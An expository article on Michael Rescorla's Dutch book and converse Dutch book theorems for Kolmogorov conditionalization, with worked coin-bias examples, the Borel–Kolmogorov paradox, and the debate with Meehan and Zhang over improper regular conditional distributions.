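# Rescorla's Dutch book and converse Dutch book theorems for Kolmogorov conditionalization

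## How can an agent update on evidence it gave probability zero?

Kolmogorov conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief after learning something that previously had probability zero. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which models a rational agent's beliefs as probabilities, and it uses the theory of conditional probability from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 monograph on the foundations of probability. Michael Rescorla's 2018 paper *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves two theorems about the rule. Where the rule applies, an agent who plans to update in any other way will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens, and an agent who follows the rule will not. The theorems extend results that go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s.

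### Credences, bets and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Bayesians tie credences to betting prices. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Given that credence, the agent has a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents, so the expected gain is zero.

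A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a net loss. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Ramsey and de Finetti independently noted that a bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone whose credences break the axioms of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 a converse, that if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at prices that match the credences guarantees a loss.

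Those results concern credences at a single moment. The standard Bayesian norm for changing them is conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, the agent replaces its credence in A with its old conditional probability of A given E. When E has positive probability, the ratio formula defines that quantity:

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

David Lewis proved that a bookie can exploit anyone who plans to depart from this formula. In Lewis's setting, the agent will learn which of finitely many propositions is true, exactly one of which must be true and each of which has positive probability. Suppose P(E) is 1/2 and P(A|E) is 0.6, but the agent plans to move to credence 0.5 in A on learning E. In advance, the bookie sells the agent three tickets at prices the agent finds fair: 30 cents for a ticket paying $1 if A and E are both true, 30 cents for one paying 60 cents if E is false, and 5 cents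 for one paying 10 cents if E is true. If E is false, the agent has spent 65 cents and collects 60, losing 5 cents. If E is true, the agent collects 10 cents and sells the bookie a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents, its new fair price. The ticket on A and E covers whatever the agent owes on that ticket, so the agent again loses 5 cents. Lewis circulated the proof in a seminar handout in 1972, and Paul Teller published it, with credit, in 1973. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987: an agent who obeys the probability axioms and updates by the ratio formula is safe from every such scheme.

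The bookie has to know beforehand what the agent will do on learning E, so the proof bears on plans for updating. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, also formulates the norm as a constraint on plans, but for a different reason. An agent may re-evaluate its earlier opinions before the evidence comes in, and changing one's mind is not irrational. It also matters that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, because a bookie can win against a conditionalizer when they overlap, according to a 2019 result of Gallow's reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

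Vann McGee went further in 1994 by letting some of the finitely many propositions have probability zero. McGee used Karl Popper's theory of conditional probability to prove a Dutch book theorem and a converse for that case. But these theorems don't cover a quantity that varies continuously, because it has infinitely many possible values.

### Why the ratio formula runs out

Suppose an agent will learn a coin's bias x, its exact chance of landing heads, and must then set its credence in A, the event that the next toss lands heads. Its initial credences about x are uniform from 0 to 1, so its credence that x lies in an interval within that range equals the interval's length. A single point has length zero, so the agent initially gives zero credence to x being exactly 0.3. If it then learns that x is 0.3, its credence in A should surely become 0.3, but the ratio formula divides zero by zero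 and is undefined.

Any probability distribution over a continuous quantity, uniform or not, must give some values probability zero. For any positive integer n, fewer than n values can each have probability above 1/n, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. So only countably many values can have positive probability, and a continuous quantity has uncountably many. Rescorla calls a change of credence on evidence that had probability zero "null updating".

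Statisticians usually use densities in place of probabilities. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, defend this practice, which is sound whenever the quantities involved have a joint density. For the coin, it gives 0.3. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, considers a number X drawn from the standard normal distribution and an agent who learns only its square. If the square is 4, the agent should, by symmetry, have credence 1/2 in each of 2 and −2. However, X and its square have no joint density, because X determines the square, and mixing probabilities with densities in Bayes' rule gives each of the two values a "probability" of 2. Saad is concerned with programming languages that automate Bayesian inference. Some fail silently on this problem, giving every simulated run a weight of zero,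 and others make the user add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model.

Null updating is normal in the sciences. Astronomers estimate a star's mass from perturbations in the orbit of a nearby planet, robots estimate their own location from sensor readings, and psychologists model vision as inference about continuous shapes, sizes and colors. Rescorla points out that the evidence in each model is the value of a continuous variable, and each exact value of such a variable has prior probability zero.

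Some philosophers would avoid the problem by requiring regularity, the doctrine that an agent should give positive credence to every proposition that could possibly be true. Such an agent could never learn anything it had given probability zero. Rescorla replies that regularity conflicts with the continuous models just described, and also with ordinary conditionalization, because an agent who updates on E by the ratio formula then has credence 0 in everything incompatible with E, much of which remains possible. The second objection works only against people who think that learning brings certainty. Richard Jeffrey, a defender of regularity, thought it rarely does, and devised an update rule in which no proposition need reach credence 1. The conflict with continuous models is harder to escape, because the counting argument above holds for every real-valued probability measure.

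A more practical doubt is that nobody observes a continuous quantity with infinite precision. A thermometer reading has a margin of error, and the resulting interval has positive probability. Rescorla largely concedes this. An agent who could learn x exactly would need uncountably many possible states of belief, one for each value, and no finite being has them. Exact observation can still be defended as an idealization, one that researchers from statistics to economics have found fruitful and a benchmark for less idealized models. Kolmogorov took this view of infinite probability spaces in general. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, quote his remark that they occur only as "idealized models of real random processes". The usefulness of the idealization is a good reason to want a theory of updating on probability-zero evidence, but it doesn't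 yet give people a reason to follow one.

### Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities

The theory starts from a set Ω of outcomes. For the coin, an outcome ω is a pair consisting of a bias and the result of the toss. Events are sets of outcomes, and the events to which the agent assigns credences form a σ-field F, meaning a family that contains Ω, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members. A probability measure P on F represents the agent's initial credences. P is countably additive, meaning that for any countable list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Rescorla assumes countable additivity throughout, although de Finetti and Leonard Savage rejected it as a requirement on credences.

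The sub-σ-field G of F contains the events whose truth or falsity the agent discovers. G is closed under complements and countable unions because an ideal reasoner who knows whether given events are true can work out whether their complements and countable unions are. In the coin example, G contains only events about the bias x, such as "x is at most 1/2" and "x is exactly 0.3", so the event A, heads, belongs to F but not to G. If the agent were going to learn only whether x is at most 1/2, G would have four members: that event, its complement, Ω and the empty set. In both cases, the agent's different possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive, because two outcomes that differ on any event in G give the agent incompatible information.

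An update rule C is the agent's plan for assigning a full set of new credences C(.|ω) at each outcome ω, where C(A|ω) is the new credence in A. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) gives a clear account of the two conditions on such a rule. First, each C(.|ω) must be a probability measure, since updating should not leave the agent with incoherent credences. Second, for every event A and every number a, the event that the new credence in A is at most a must belong to G. This condition, called G-measurability, is meant to ensure that the new credences depend only on what the agent has learned. For example, a plan to have credence 1 in heads if the coin lands heads, and 0 if it lands tails, would be perfectly accurate about the toss, but it is not G-measurable because the agent learns only the coin's bias, not how it lands.

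These conditions still allow foolish plans, such as having credence 1 − x in heads on learning x. Kolmogorov's remaining requirement, the integral formula, ties the new credences to the old ones:

P(A and B) = ∫_B C(A|ω) dP(ω), for every A in F and every B in G.

The right side adds up the planned credences in A over all the outcomes in B, weighted by the initial credences. If B has positive probability, dividing both sides by P(B) turns the left side into the ratio P(A|B) and the right side into the average credence in A that the agent would have after learning its evidence, given that B is true. So the planned credences may vary within B, but they must average to P(A|B). The requirement constrains the agent's response to a single event of probability zero only through the larger events that contain it.

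An update rule that satisfies the integral formula is a regular conditional distribution, or rcd. Kolmogorov conditionalization is the norm that an agent should update with some rcd whenever one exists.

For the coin, the rule that gives A credence x on learning x is an rcd. (It also gives credence 1 to the bias being x.) To check the integral formula on the event B that x is at most 1/2, start with the right side:

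∫ x dx from 0 to 1/2 = 1/8.

For the left side, we can model the toss by drawing a second number u uniformly from 0 to 1 and calling it heads when u is less than x. The pair (x, u) is then a random point in the unit square. The points where the toss is heads and x is at most 1/2 form a triangle with base 1/2 and height 1/2, whose area is also 1/8. By the same reasoning, both sides equal (b² − a²)/2 for any interval from a to b.

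The foolish rule, credence 1 − x, shows why the formula has to hold for every B in G. The rule averages 1/2 over the whole space, which matches the initial credence in heads, but on B it gives 3/8 instead of 1/8.

If the agent learns only whether x is at most 1/2, measurability requires the credence in heads to be a constant c throughout B, and the integral formula becomes c × 1/2 = 1/8. So c is 1/4, which agrees with the ratio formula. On the other half of the interval, the credence is 3/4. More generally, when G comes from a finite partition whose cells all have positive probability, there is exactly one rcd, and the ratio formula defines it. Lewis's setting is therefore a special case of Kolmogorov's.

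Existence is harder to prove in the general case. For any single event A, a G-measurable function that satisfies the integral formula always exists; Kolmogorov obtained it from a theorem that Otton Nikodym had proved in 1930. The difficulty is choosing the functions for different events so that they form a probability measure at each outcome. Each function may take unsuitable values on a set of outcomes with probability zero, and uncountably many events can produce uncountably many such sets, whose union need not have probability zero. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the usual remedy for a real-valued quantity. One first fixes the conditional probabilities that the quantity lies below each rational number. Because the rationals are countable, the union of the exceptional sets has probability zero, and one can substitute any fixed distribution on that union.

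The remedy carries over to every Borel space, where an rcd exists for every P and every G. A Borel space is one whose outcomes can be matched one-to-one with a Borel subset of the interval from 0 to 1 so that events correspond to events in both directions. Borel sets are those that can be built from intervals by countable set operations. According to Rescorla, virtually all the probability spaces in Bayesian decision theory are Borel spaces, including the coin's. On other spaces, an rcd may not exist. Rcds are also generally not unique outside the ratio-formula case, and some are improper, meaning that they do not always give credence 1 to what the agent has learned.

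### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

On this theory, the probability of A given an event of probability zero is defined only relative to G, and its value can change with G. The standard illustration comes from a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Émile Borel analyzed it in 1909, and Kolmogorov discussed it in 1933.

A point is chosen at random on a globe, with equal areas equally probable. An agent learns that the point lies on a certain great circle through the poles. How confident should the agent be that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator?

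Suppose first that the agent learned this by finding out which pair of opposite meridians the point lies on. G then consists of events about meridians. Two neighboring meridians enclose a thin wedge that is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so more of its area lies near the equator. The density at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, and the stretch within 30 degrees of the equator gets probability sin 30°, or 1/2.

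The agent could instead learn the point's latitude on a different grid, turned so that the same great circle is its equator. Neighboring lines of latitude enclose a band of nearly even width, so the density along the circle is uniform. The same stretch as before consists of four 30-degree arcs, which make up 120 of the circle's 360 degrees, so its probability is 1/3. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, obtain the same two figures from two ways of measuring distance on the globe.

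Both answers satisfy the integral formula, each for its own G. Kolmogorov concluded that one cannot condition on an "isolated hypothesis with probability zero", only on such a hypothesis as one member of a family of alternatives. Relabeling the alternatives does not change the answer. An agent who learns the square of the coin's bias instead of the bias acquires the same G and ends up with the same credence in heads. The two grids on the globe give different answers because they differ in what else the agent might have learned, which is another pair of meridians in one case and another line of latitude in the other.

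Many philosophers dislike this result and want conditional probabilities that depend on the event alone, but it has a good deal in its favor as an account of learning. Borel had already connected the puzzle with measurement. Shafer and Vovk recount his remark that someone who finds longitude by astronomical observation measures an angle, and that a given error in the angle covers more ground at the equator than near the poles. Trésor and Lukashchuk tested a related idea by simulating an instrument that reports one angle of a rotating body's orientation. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, an analyst's 90 percent intervals were well calibrated when the analyst conditioned according to the geometry of the instrument, but not when the analyst used the wrong geometry. The two analyses differed more as the noise grew.

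Yan and colleagues add the more basic point that conditioning on a variable gives a family of distributions, one for each value. These combine into probabilities for ordinary events, as the coin's credences did when they summed to 1/8. A distribution conditional on one great circle, without specified alternatives, cannot be combined this way, so nothing in the agent's prior credences could count for or against it.

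## How do the two theorems work?

The theorems concern an agent who can bet at two times. At time 1 the agent has credences P. It then learns, for each event in G, whether it is true, and at time 2 the agent has the credences C(.|ω) that its update rule gives for the actual outcome ω. A bookie offers one bet at each time. The bookie knows P and C from the start and learns exactly what the agent learns, so in the coin example the bookie never knows more about the coin than the agent.

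### The betting set-up

A bet assigns the agent a net gain, positive or negative, at each outcome. The agent accepts a bet if its expected gain, calculated from the agent's credences when the bookie offers it, is zero or more, and rejects it if the expected gain is negative or undefined. Rescorla regards this policy as rationally permissible, not as obligatory. Limiting the bookie to one bet at a time is harmless, because finitely many bets offered together add up to a single bet. Rescorla leaves out infinite collections of bets because each bet in one may be acceptable even though the whole package is not.

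The second bet may depend on what the bookie has learned about G. A bookie strategy Y is a rule that assigns a bet Y_ω to each outcome ω. An agent who accepts Y_ω gains Y_ω(v) if the bet is settled by outcome v. In an actual bet, the same outcome ω determines both which bet the bookie offers and what it pays, so the agent gains Y_ω(ω).

Separating the roles before merging them again lets Rescorla state a condition on Y called joint measurability. Y, as a function of ω and v together, must be measurable with respect to the σ-field G⊗F. This σ-field contains the sets of pairs (ω, v) that can be built, by complements and countable unions, from "rectangles" B × A, where B is in G and A is in F. The condition is meant to capture the idea that an observer who knows what the bookie learned, and which events in F occurred, should be able to work out how much the bet paid. It also guarantees that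 the bookie's choice depends only on G, since two outcomes that agree on every event in G must lead to the same offer.

A strong Dutch book consists of a first bet X, acceptable to the agent at time 1, and a bookie strategy Y that together leave the agent with a net loss at every outcome. At outcomes where the agent accepts the second bet, Y_ω, the two bets combined must lose money, and where it rejects Y_ω, X alone must lose money.

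A weak Dutch book also starts with an acceptable first bet, but the agent need not always lose money. At time 1, the agent must assign positive probability to accepting the second bet and ending with a net loss, and zero probability to ending with a net gain.

The two theorems are as follows, for any probability measure P on F, any sub-σ-field G of F and any update rule C.

Dutch book theorem: if C is not an rcd for P given G, then there is a strong Dutch book against C.

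Converse Dutch book theorem: if C is an rcd for P given G, then there is no weak Dutch book against C.

The second result rules out strong books too, because every strong book is also a weak one. We only need to check that the agent has a positive probability of accepting the second bet. If that probability were zero, the first bet would lose money with probability 1, and the agent would have rejected it at time 1. So an update rule is vulnerable to both kinds of book or to neither.

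The first theorem implies that on the unusual probability spaces where no rcd exists, every update rule is open to a strong Dutch book. The agent could instead choose its new credence in each event separately, so that each choice satisfied the integral formula, but at some outcomes the resulting credences would violate countable additivity. Rescorla advises against starting with credences for which no rcd exists. This advice seems easy to follow, since the standard examples all involve a nonmeasurable set.

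### Building a Dutch book

Suppose C is not an rcd. Then C violates the integral formula for at least one event A. As the previous section explained, some G-measurable function P_G(A|ω) satisfies the formula for A even when no rcd exists. The planned credence C(A|ω) must differ from P_G(A|ω) with positive probability, because two functions that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same integrals. So C(A|ω) is less than P_G(A|ω) with positive probability or greater than it with positive probability.

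Suppose C(A|ω) is too low, and let D be the set of outcomes ω at which it is less than P_G(A|ω). Both functions are G-measurable, so D belongs to G. The agent and the bookie therefore know at time 2 whether D is true, and they can calculate the values of both functions.

For the coin, the correct credence in heads on learning the bias x is x. Consider an agent who plans to adopt credence x/2 when x is at most 1/2, and x otherwise. On learning that the bias is 0.4, for example, this agent will be certain that the bias is 0.4 and yet have credence 0.2 in heads. D is the event that x is greater than 0 and at most 1/2, and it has probability 1/2. (A bias of exactly 0 falls outside D because half of zero is still zero.)

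The bookie could not make a Dutch book against an agent who went wrong only at x = 0.3, because the mistake would have probability zero and the agent's rule would still be an rcd.

At time 1, the bookie sells the agent a conditional bet. If D is true, the agent will buy a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, at a price of P_G(A|ω). If D is false, the bet is off. In the coin example the price is x dollars, so the two sides agree on a formula for the price before either knows the figure. The agent's expected payoff is P(A and D). Its expected payment is

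∫_D P_G(A|ω) dP(ω),

which equals P(A and D) by the integral formula. Both are 1/8 for the coin. The bet is fair, and the agent accepts it.

At time 2, if D is true, the bookie offers to buy an identical ticket from the agent for C(A|ω). This is the agent's new credence in A, so the agent considers the price fair and sells. In the coin example, it receives x/2. The agent now holds one ticket on heads and owes an identical one, so their payoffs cancel. It paid x and got back x/2, so it loses x/2 however the coin lands.

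In general the two bets cost the agent P_G(A|ω) − C(A|ω) when D is true and nothing when D is false. They already make a weak Dutch book. To make it a strong one, the bookie needs to take some money from the agent when D is false, and can do so by giving back part of the winnings when D is true. The bookie therefore adds a side bet at time 1. When D is true, the side bet pays the agent

(1 − P(D)) × [P_G(A|ω) − C(A|ω)],

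and when D is false, the agent pays

∫_D [P_G(A|ω) − C(A|ω)] dP(ω).

For the coin, P(D) is 1/2 and the agent's credence falls short by x/2, so the side bet pays x/4 when D is true. The integral of x/2 from 0 to 1/2 is 1/16, so the agent pays 1/16 when D is false.

The side bet is also fair at time 1. The agent expects to receive the integral of x/4 from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/32, and to pay 1/2 × 1/16, which is also 1/32. The two amounts cancel in general because both equal (1 − P(D)) times the integral of the shortfall over D.

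With all three bets, the coin agent loses x/4 when D is true and 1/16 when D is false. The table gives its net gains in dollars for two biases.

| Outcome | Conditional bet (time 1) | Ticket sold back (time 2) | Side bet (time 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.4, heads | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| x = 0.4, tails | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| x = 0.8, heads or tails | 0 | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |

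Lewis's finite argument, which Skyrms sets out in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993), has the same parts. In the previous section's example, the two 30-cent tickets together amount to the conditional bet, and the 5-cent ticket is the side bet. The agent's sure loss is the shortfall times P(E), which is 5 cents here, and Rescorla's formulas give the same amount.

In the coin example, the loss varies because the shortfall varies. The bookie could make the loss constant by replacing the side bet with a ticket that pays x/2 when D is true and nothing otherwise. The ticket's fair price is 1/16, and the agent would then lose exactly 1/16 at every outcome.

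If the planned credence is too high, the bookie reverses all the bets. Suppose the agent would have credence 0.5 in heads on learning that the bias is 0.4. At time 1, the bookie arranges to buy a ticket from the agent for 40 cents if the agent learns this, and at time 2 sells one back for 50 cents. This case also follows from the previous one without a new calculation, because a credence that is too high in heads is too low in tails.

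So far every bet has an expected gain of zero, so an agent indifferent to fair bets might decline them. The bookie can give the agent a reason to accept by adding a small premium, or "sweetener", to each bet. In the finite setting, Skyrms has the bookie's counterpart pay a flat amount on each transaction, small enough that the premiums total less than the guaranteed profit. A flat premium would not work for the coin book as the table gives it, because the agent's loss when D is true, x/4, is smaller than any fixed amount when x is close enough to zero. Rescorla's sweetener shrinks along with the loss. It is a quarter of that loss, or x/16 for the coin, and the bookie adds it to each of the three bets. Every bet then has a positive expected gain, but the agent still loses x/16 when D is true and 1/16 when it is false.

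### Why an rcd is safe

The coin agent's trouble comes from a disagreement between its present and future valuations. Consider the second bet by itself: if D is true, the agent sells a ticket on heads for x/2. At time 2 the agent values this bet at zero, whatever bias it has learned. But it can also evaluate the bet at time 1, as part of a plan to accept it if the bookie offers it. From that standpoint, the agent expects to receive

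∫ x/2 dx from 0 to 1/2 = 1/16

and to pay out 1/8, the initial probability that the coin lands heads and x is at most 1/2. So the plan is worth −1/16. The agent is going to accept, bias by bias, an arrangement that it already expects to lose money on.

This figure accounts for the whole loss. The conditional bet and the side bet are both fair at time 1, so the complete package is worth −1/16 to the agent at that time. The side bet only changes how the loss is distributed over the outcomes. In *Coherence*, Skyrms similarly describes Lewis's Dutch book as a symptom of commitment to two different betting ratios for the same conditional bet. The coin agent's two ratios are x and x/2.

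If the agent followed the rcd instead, the bookie would have to pay x for the ticket. The agent would then expect to receive 1/8, and the plan would be worth zero at time 1 as well as at time 2.

Rescorla proves a lemma that extends this agreement to every rcd and every bookie strategy. Suppose C is an rcd and Z is a bookie strategy. Let V(ω) be the expected gain from the bet Z_ω, calculated at time 2 with the credences C(.|ω). Then

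∫ Z_ω(ω) dP(ω) = ∫ V(ω) dP(ω),

provided the integral on the left exists. The left side is the value at time 1 of a plan to accept whatever the bookie later offers. The right side is the average of the values that the agent will put on those offers at time 2, weighted by its initial credences.

The simplest strategies show where the equation comes from. Choose an event B in G and an event A in F, and suppose the bookie will give the agent a free $1 ticket on A if B is true, and nothing otherwise. At time 1, this gift is worth P(A and B). At time 2, it is worth C(A|ω) if B is true and zero if B is false, which averages to

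∫_B C(A|ω) dP(ω).

The two values are equal by the integral formula. The proof of the lemma uses the formula only in this step.

A gift of this kind corresponds to a single rectangle B × A. The remaining steps extend the equation to more complicated strategies. Countable additivity extends it from rectangles to every set in G⊗F. Adding finitely many such gifts in different amounts gives strategies with finitely many possible payoffs, and limits of these cover every jointly measurable strategy that never loses the agent money. For a strategy with both gains and losses, Rescorla applies the result to each separately and subtracts. Rescorla notes that the lemma also follows from the conditional Fubini theorem, but proves it directly because a self-contained proof of that theorem is hard to find.

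The converse theorem now needs only a short argument, modeled on Skyrms's for the finite case. Skyrms's idea was that if an agent conditionalizes, an opponent who bets today can get any payoffs that betting later would allow. A Dutch book spread over two times would therefore amount to a Dutch book at a single time, which is impossible if the agent's credences obey the probability axioms. Rescorla likewise converts the two bets into a single bet.

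Suppose, for contradiction, that the bookie has a weak Dutch book (X, Y) against an agent who updates with an rcd. Let Z be the modified strategy in which the bookie makes the second offer only where the agent would accept it, and offers nothing elsewhere. The outcomes at which the agent would accept form an event in G, so Z is still a legitimate strategy. Z doesn't change the agent's winnings or losses, since the agent would have rejected the missing offers anyway.

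Every remaining bet has an expected gain of zero or more at time 2. The average of these expected gains is therefore zero or more, and by the lemma so is the expected gain of the whole plan at time 1. The first bet X is acceptable at time 1, so its expected gain is also zero or more. Together, X and the plan pay X(ω) + Z_ω(ω). Their combined expected gain at time 1 is the sum of their expected gains, so it cannot be negative.

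But (X, Y) is supposed to be a weak Dutch book, so this combined bet has a positive probability of losing money and zero probability of making any. Its expected gain must be negative. No bet can meet both requirements, so there is no weak Dutch book.

It remains to show that the plan has a well-defined expected gain at time 1, because the lemma requires one and Rescorla allows bets with unbounded and even infinite gains. This follows from the assumption of a Dutch book. If the combined bet almost never makes money, then any gain on the second bet is almost always no larger than the loss on X at the same outcome. The losses on X have a finite expectation, since otherwise the agent would not have accepted X, so the gains on the second bet also have a finite expectation.

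The coin agent shows what goes wrong without the integral formula. Its second bet is acceptable at every bias, so the bet's time-2 values average zero, but the plan is worth −1/16 at time 1. The combined bet can then have a negative expected gain even though the agent accepts each part when the bookie offers it.

The proof also relies on joint measurability, because the lemma applies only to strategies that can be built from rectangles. The proof does not require the rcd to be proper, so the theorem covers even an agent who plans to give credence zero to the evidence they learn. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, reject the measurability condition in this case and conclude that such an agent can be Dutch booked.

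## Can a Kolmogorov conditionalizer be Dutch booked after all?

Rescorla disagrees with Meehan and Zhang about improper rcds. An update rule is proper at an outcome ω if, at ω, it gives credence 1 to every event in G that contains ω, which are the events the agent learns to be true. The coin rule is proper everywhere. Whether a bookie can exploit an agent with an improper rcd depends on which betting strategies the bookie may use.

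### Learning a point and keeping the prior

Suppose a machine picks a point uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1. F contains the Borel sets, and G contains every countable set and every set whose complement is countable. The set {0.3} is countable, so the agent learns whether the point is 0.3. The same holds for every other number in the interval, so the agent learns exactly which point the machine picked.

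Consider an agent who ignores this and keeps its initial credences, so that C(A|ω) = P(A) at every ω. The rule is G-measurable because it is constant in ω. To check the integral formula, take any B in G. If B is countable, both sides are zero. If B's complement is countable, B has probability 1 and both sides equal P(A). So the rule is an rcd. But an agent who follows it and learns that the point is 0.3 will still have credence 0 that it is 0.3.

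No other rcd does much better. On this space, a G-measurable function must be constant outside some countable set, and the integral formula then requires the constant to be P(A). Every rcd therefore keeps the prior with probability 1. Because every event in G has probability 0 or 1, and differences of probability zero don't affect the integrals, the formula in effect imposes the same requirement on this agent as on one who learns nothing, for whom keeping the prior is the right response.

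The obvious alternative, becoming certain of the point, is not an update rule because it is not G-measurable. It would give the event "the point is at most 1/2" credence 1 at outcomes where the event is true and 0 where it is false. That event and its complement are both uncountable, so neither belongs to G.

Infinite coin tossing provides a more familiar example. Suppose an agent learns whether each tail event occurs. A tail event is one that no finite number of tosses can affect, such as "all but finitely many tosses land heads". If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, each tail event has probability 0 or 1, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, so keeping the prior is again an rcd. But the agent has learned enough to narrow the sequence down to a countable family whose members differ from one another in only finitely many places, and the prior gives that family probability 0. *Improper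 Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2001) gives general conditions for this extreme kind of impropriety and shows that they apply to tail events and to symmetric events, which are those that rearranging finitely many tosses cannot affect. *Remarks on the theory of conditional probability* (Seidenfeld 2000) uses such cases to compare the countably additive theory with a finitely additive rival.

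Whether impropriety arises depends largely on whether G is countably generated, meaning that one can build it from countably many events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1975 that if F is countably generated and G is not, no rcd is proper everywhere. Seidenfeld and colleagues report that if G is countably generated, every rcd is proper with probability 1. Berti and Rigo (2007) show in *0-1 Laws for Regular Conditional Distributions* that an rcd is proper with probability 1 if and only if G is countably generated once one sets aside some event of probability zero.

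The events "x is at most q", for rational q, generate the coin's G, so G is countably generated. Even in such cases, removing the last exceptions may be impossible. Blackwell and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski showed in 1963 that when the agent learns the value of a random variable on a Borel space, an everywhere proper rcd exists only if the variable's possible values form a Borel set, which they do not for some variables.

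### A bet the agent always loses

Return to the agent who keeps its prior, and suppose the machine picks 0.3. The bookie, who has learned this too, offers a bet on which the agent pays $1 if the point is 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The agent has credence 0 that it will have to pay, so it considers the bet fair, accepts it and loses $1. The bookie has a corresponding bet ready for every other point:

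Y_ω(v) = −1 if v = ω, and 0 otherwise.

The bookie doesn't need a bet at time 1. The bookie could even promise the agent 50 cents if the point is anything other than 0.3. The agent would then expect to gain 50 cents, but would still lose $1 every time.

This does not contradict Rescorla's converse theorem, because the strategy is not jointly measurable. The agent loses at the pairs (ω, v) with ω = v, which form the diagonal of the square. If the strategy were jointly measurable, the diagonal would belong to G⊗F. For B in G and A in F, the slice of the rectangle B × A at ω, meaning the set of v such that (ω, v) is in the rectangle, is A if ω is in B and empty otherwise. Since B or its complement is countable, the slice is the same for all but countably many ω. Complements and countable unions preserve this property, so every set in G⊗F has it. The diagonal is not in G⊗F, because its slice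 at ω is {ω}, which is different for every ω.

Meehan and Zhang replace joint measurability with a weaker condition. As Rescorla describes it, they require only that for every number a, the event that Y_ω(ω) is at most a belongs to F. In their view, only the diagonal values Y_ω(ω) matter, because the true outcome fixes both the offer and the payoff. Here Y_ω(ω) is −1 at every outcome, so the event is either the whole space or the empty set. Both belong to F, so the strategy is legitimate.

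Meehan and Zhang say that it is irrational, and makes one "easily Dutch bookable", to plan to assign credence zero to one's evidence. They propose a revised norm, Kolmogorov–Blackwell conditionalization, and prove a Dutch book theorem and its converse. According to Rescorla, their theorems establish that an update rule avoids every Dutch book of the kind they consider if and only if it is an rcd that is proper with probability 1. Meehan and Zhang also endorse a norm they call Evidential Certainty: "one should be certain of one's total evidence."

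A proper rcd is safe even from this larger class of strategies. After learning that the coin's bias is 0.3, the agent is certain of it, and so is certain that the true outcome is one at which the bookie would make the offer it now faces. It therefore values the offer as if it were part of a single bet, fixed in advance, that pays Y_v(v) at each outcome v. The integral formula ensures that these time-2 values average to the value of that single bet at time 1, and the rest of Rescorla's proof still applies. An agent that keeps its prior lacks this certainty, so it values the bet on 0.3 almost entirely by what the bet would pay at other points, where the bookie would have offered something else.

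### Is the loss a sure one?

Rescorla replies that the bet on the learned point does not inflict a sure loss. The weaker condition presupposes that the bookie's information is true. Even if the information is true, the bookie may not know that, or the agent may not know that the bookie knows. The agent therefore can't rule out that the bookie will be unable to detect the loss and so won't collect the winnings. Joint measurability is supposed to exclude such undetectable losses.

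The reply doesn't fit the example. The bookie has offered a particular bet, on which the agent pays if the point is 0.3. To collect, the bookie only needs to find out that the point is 0.3, and that event belongs to F. An observer who knows the bet and the point can see who won by checking that the pair (0.3, 0.3) lies on the diagonal. It doesn't matter that the whole diagonal can't be built from countably many rectangles. So joint measurability excludes some losses that are easy to detect.

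A better defense of the condition is that it restricts the bookie in the same way as the agent. In this example, G-measurability forces the agent to adopt the same credences at all but countably many points. By the argument about slices, joint measurability likewise forces the bookie to offer the same bet at all but countably many points. Under Meehan and Zhang's condition, the bookie can respond to the exact point while the agent cannot, so the bookie's guaranteed profit may be due more to this disadvantage than to any foolishness in the agent's plan.

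But if neither party can act on the exact point, it is odd to say that they have learned it. In *A Notion of Conditional Probability and Some of Its Consequences*, Berti, Dreassi and Rigo call it "quite dangerous" to interpret G as the events whose truth or falsity one knows. They argue that the update rule should be proper everywhere for that interpretation to make sense. They develop an alternative theory that requires properness and gives up G-measurability. In the example, the only plan their theory allows is to become certain of the point. This plan is safe from Dutch books, since an agent who knows the outcome will never accept a losing bet at time 2. By contrast, Meehan and Zhang's theorem leaves the agent no safe option here, because every rcd is improper with probability 1.

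The alternative theory has its own problems. Two acceptable plans for the same prior can differ with positive probability, which cannot happen with rcds on ordinary spaces. In addition, Dubins and Karel Prikry showed that the standard axioms of set theory do not decide whether the uniform distribution has an acceptable plan for every division of the interval into Borel sets.

The two sides of the dispute agree whenever G is countably generated, as it is in the coin example and every other case of learning the value of a real-valued quantity. Every rcd is then proper with probability 1, so on either condition the rcds are exactly the update rules that avoid a Dutch book. Rescorla thinks the remaining cases matter little, because learning the truth about every event in a G that is not countably generated would require a mind that could entertain uncountably many propositions at once. He also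 knows of no scientific model of learning that uses such a G.

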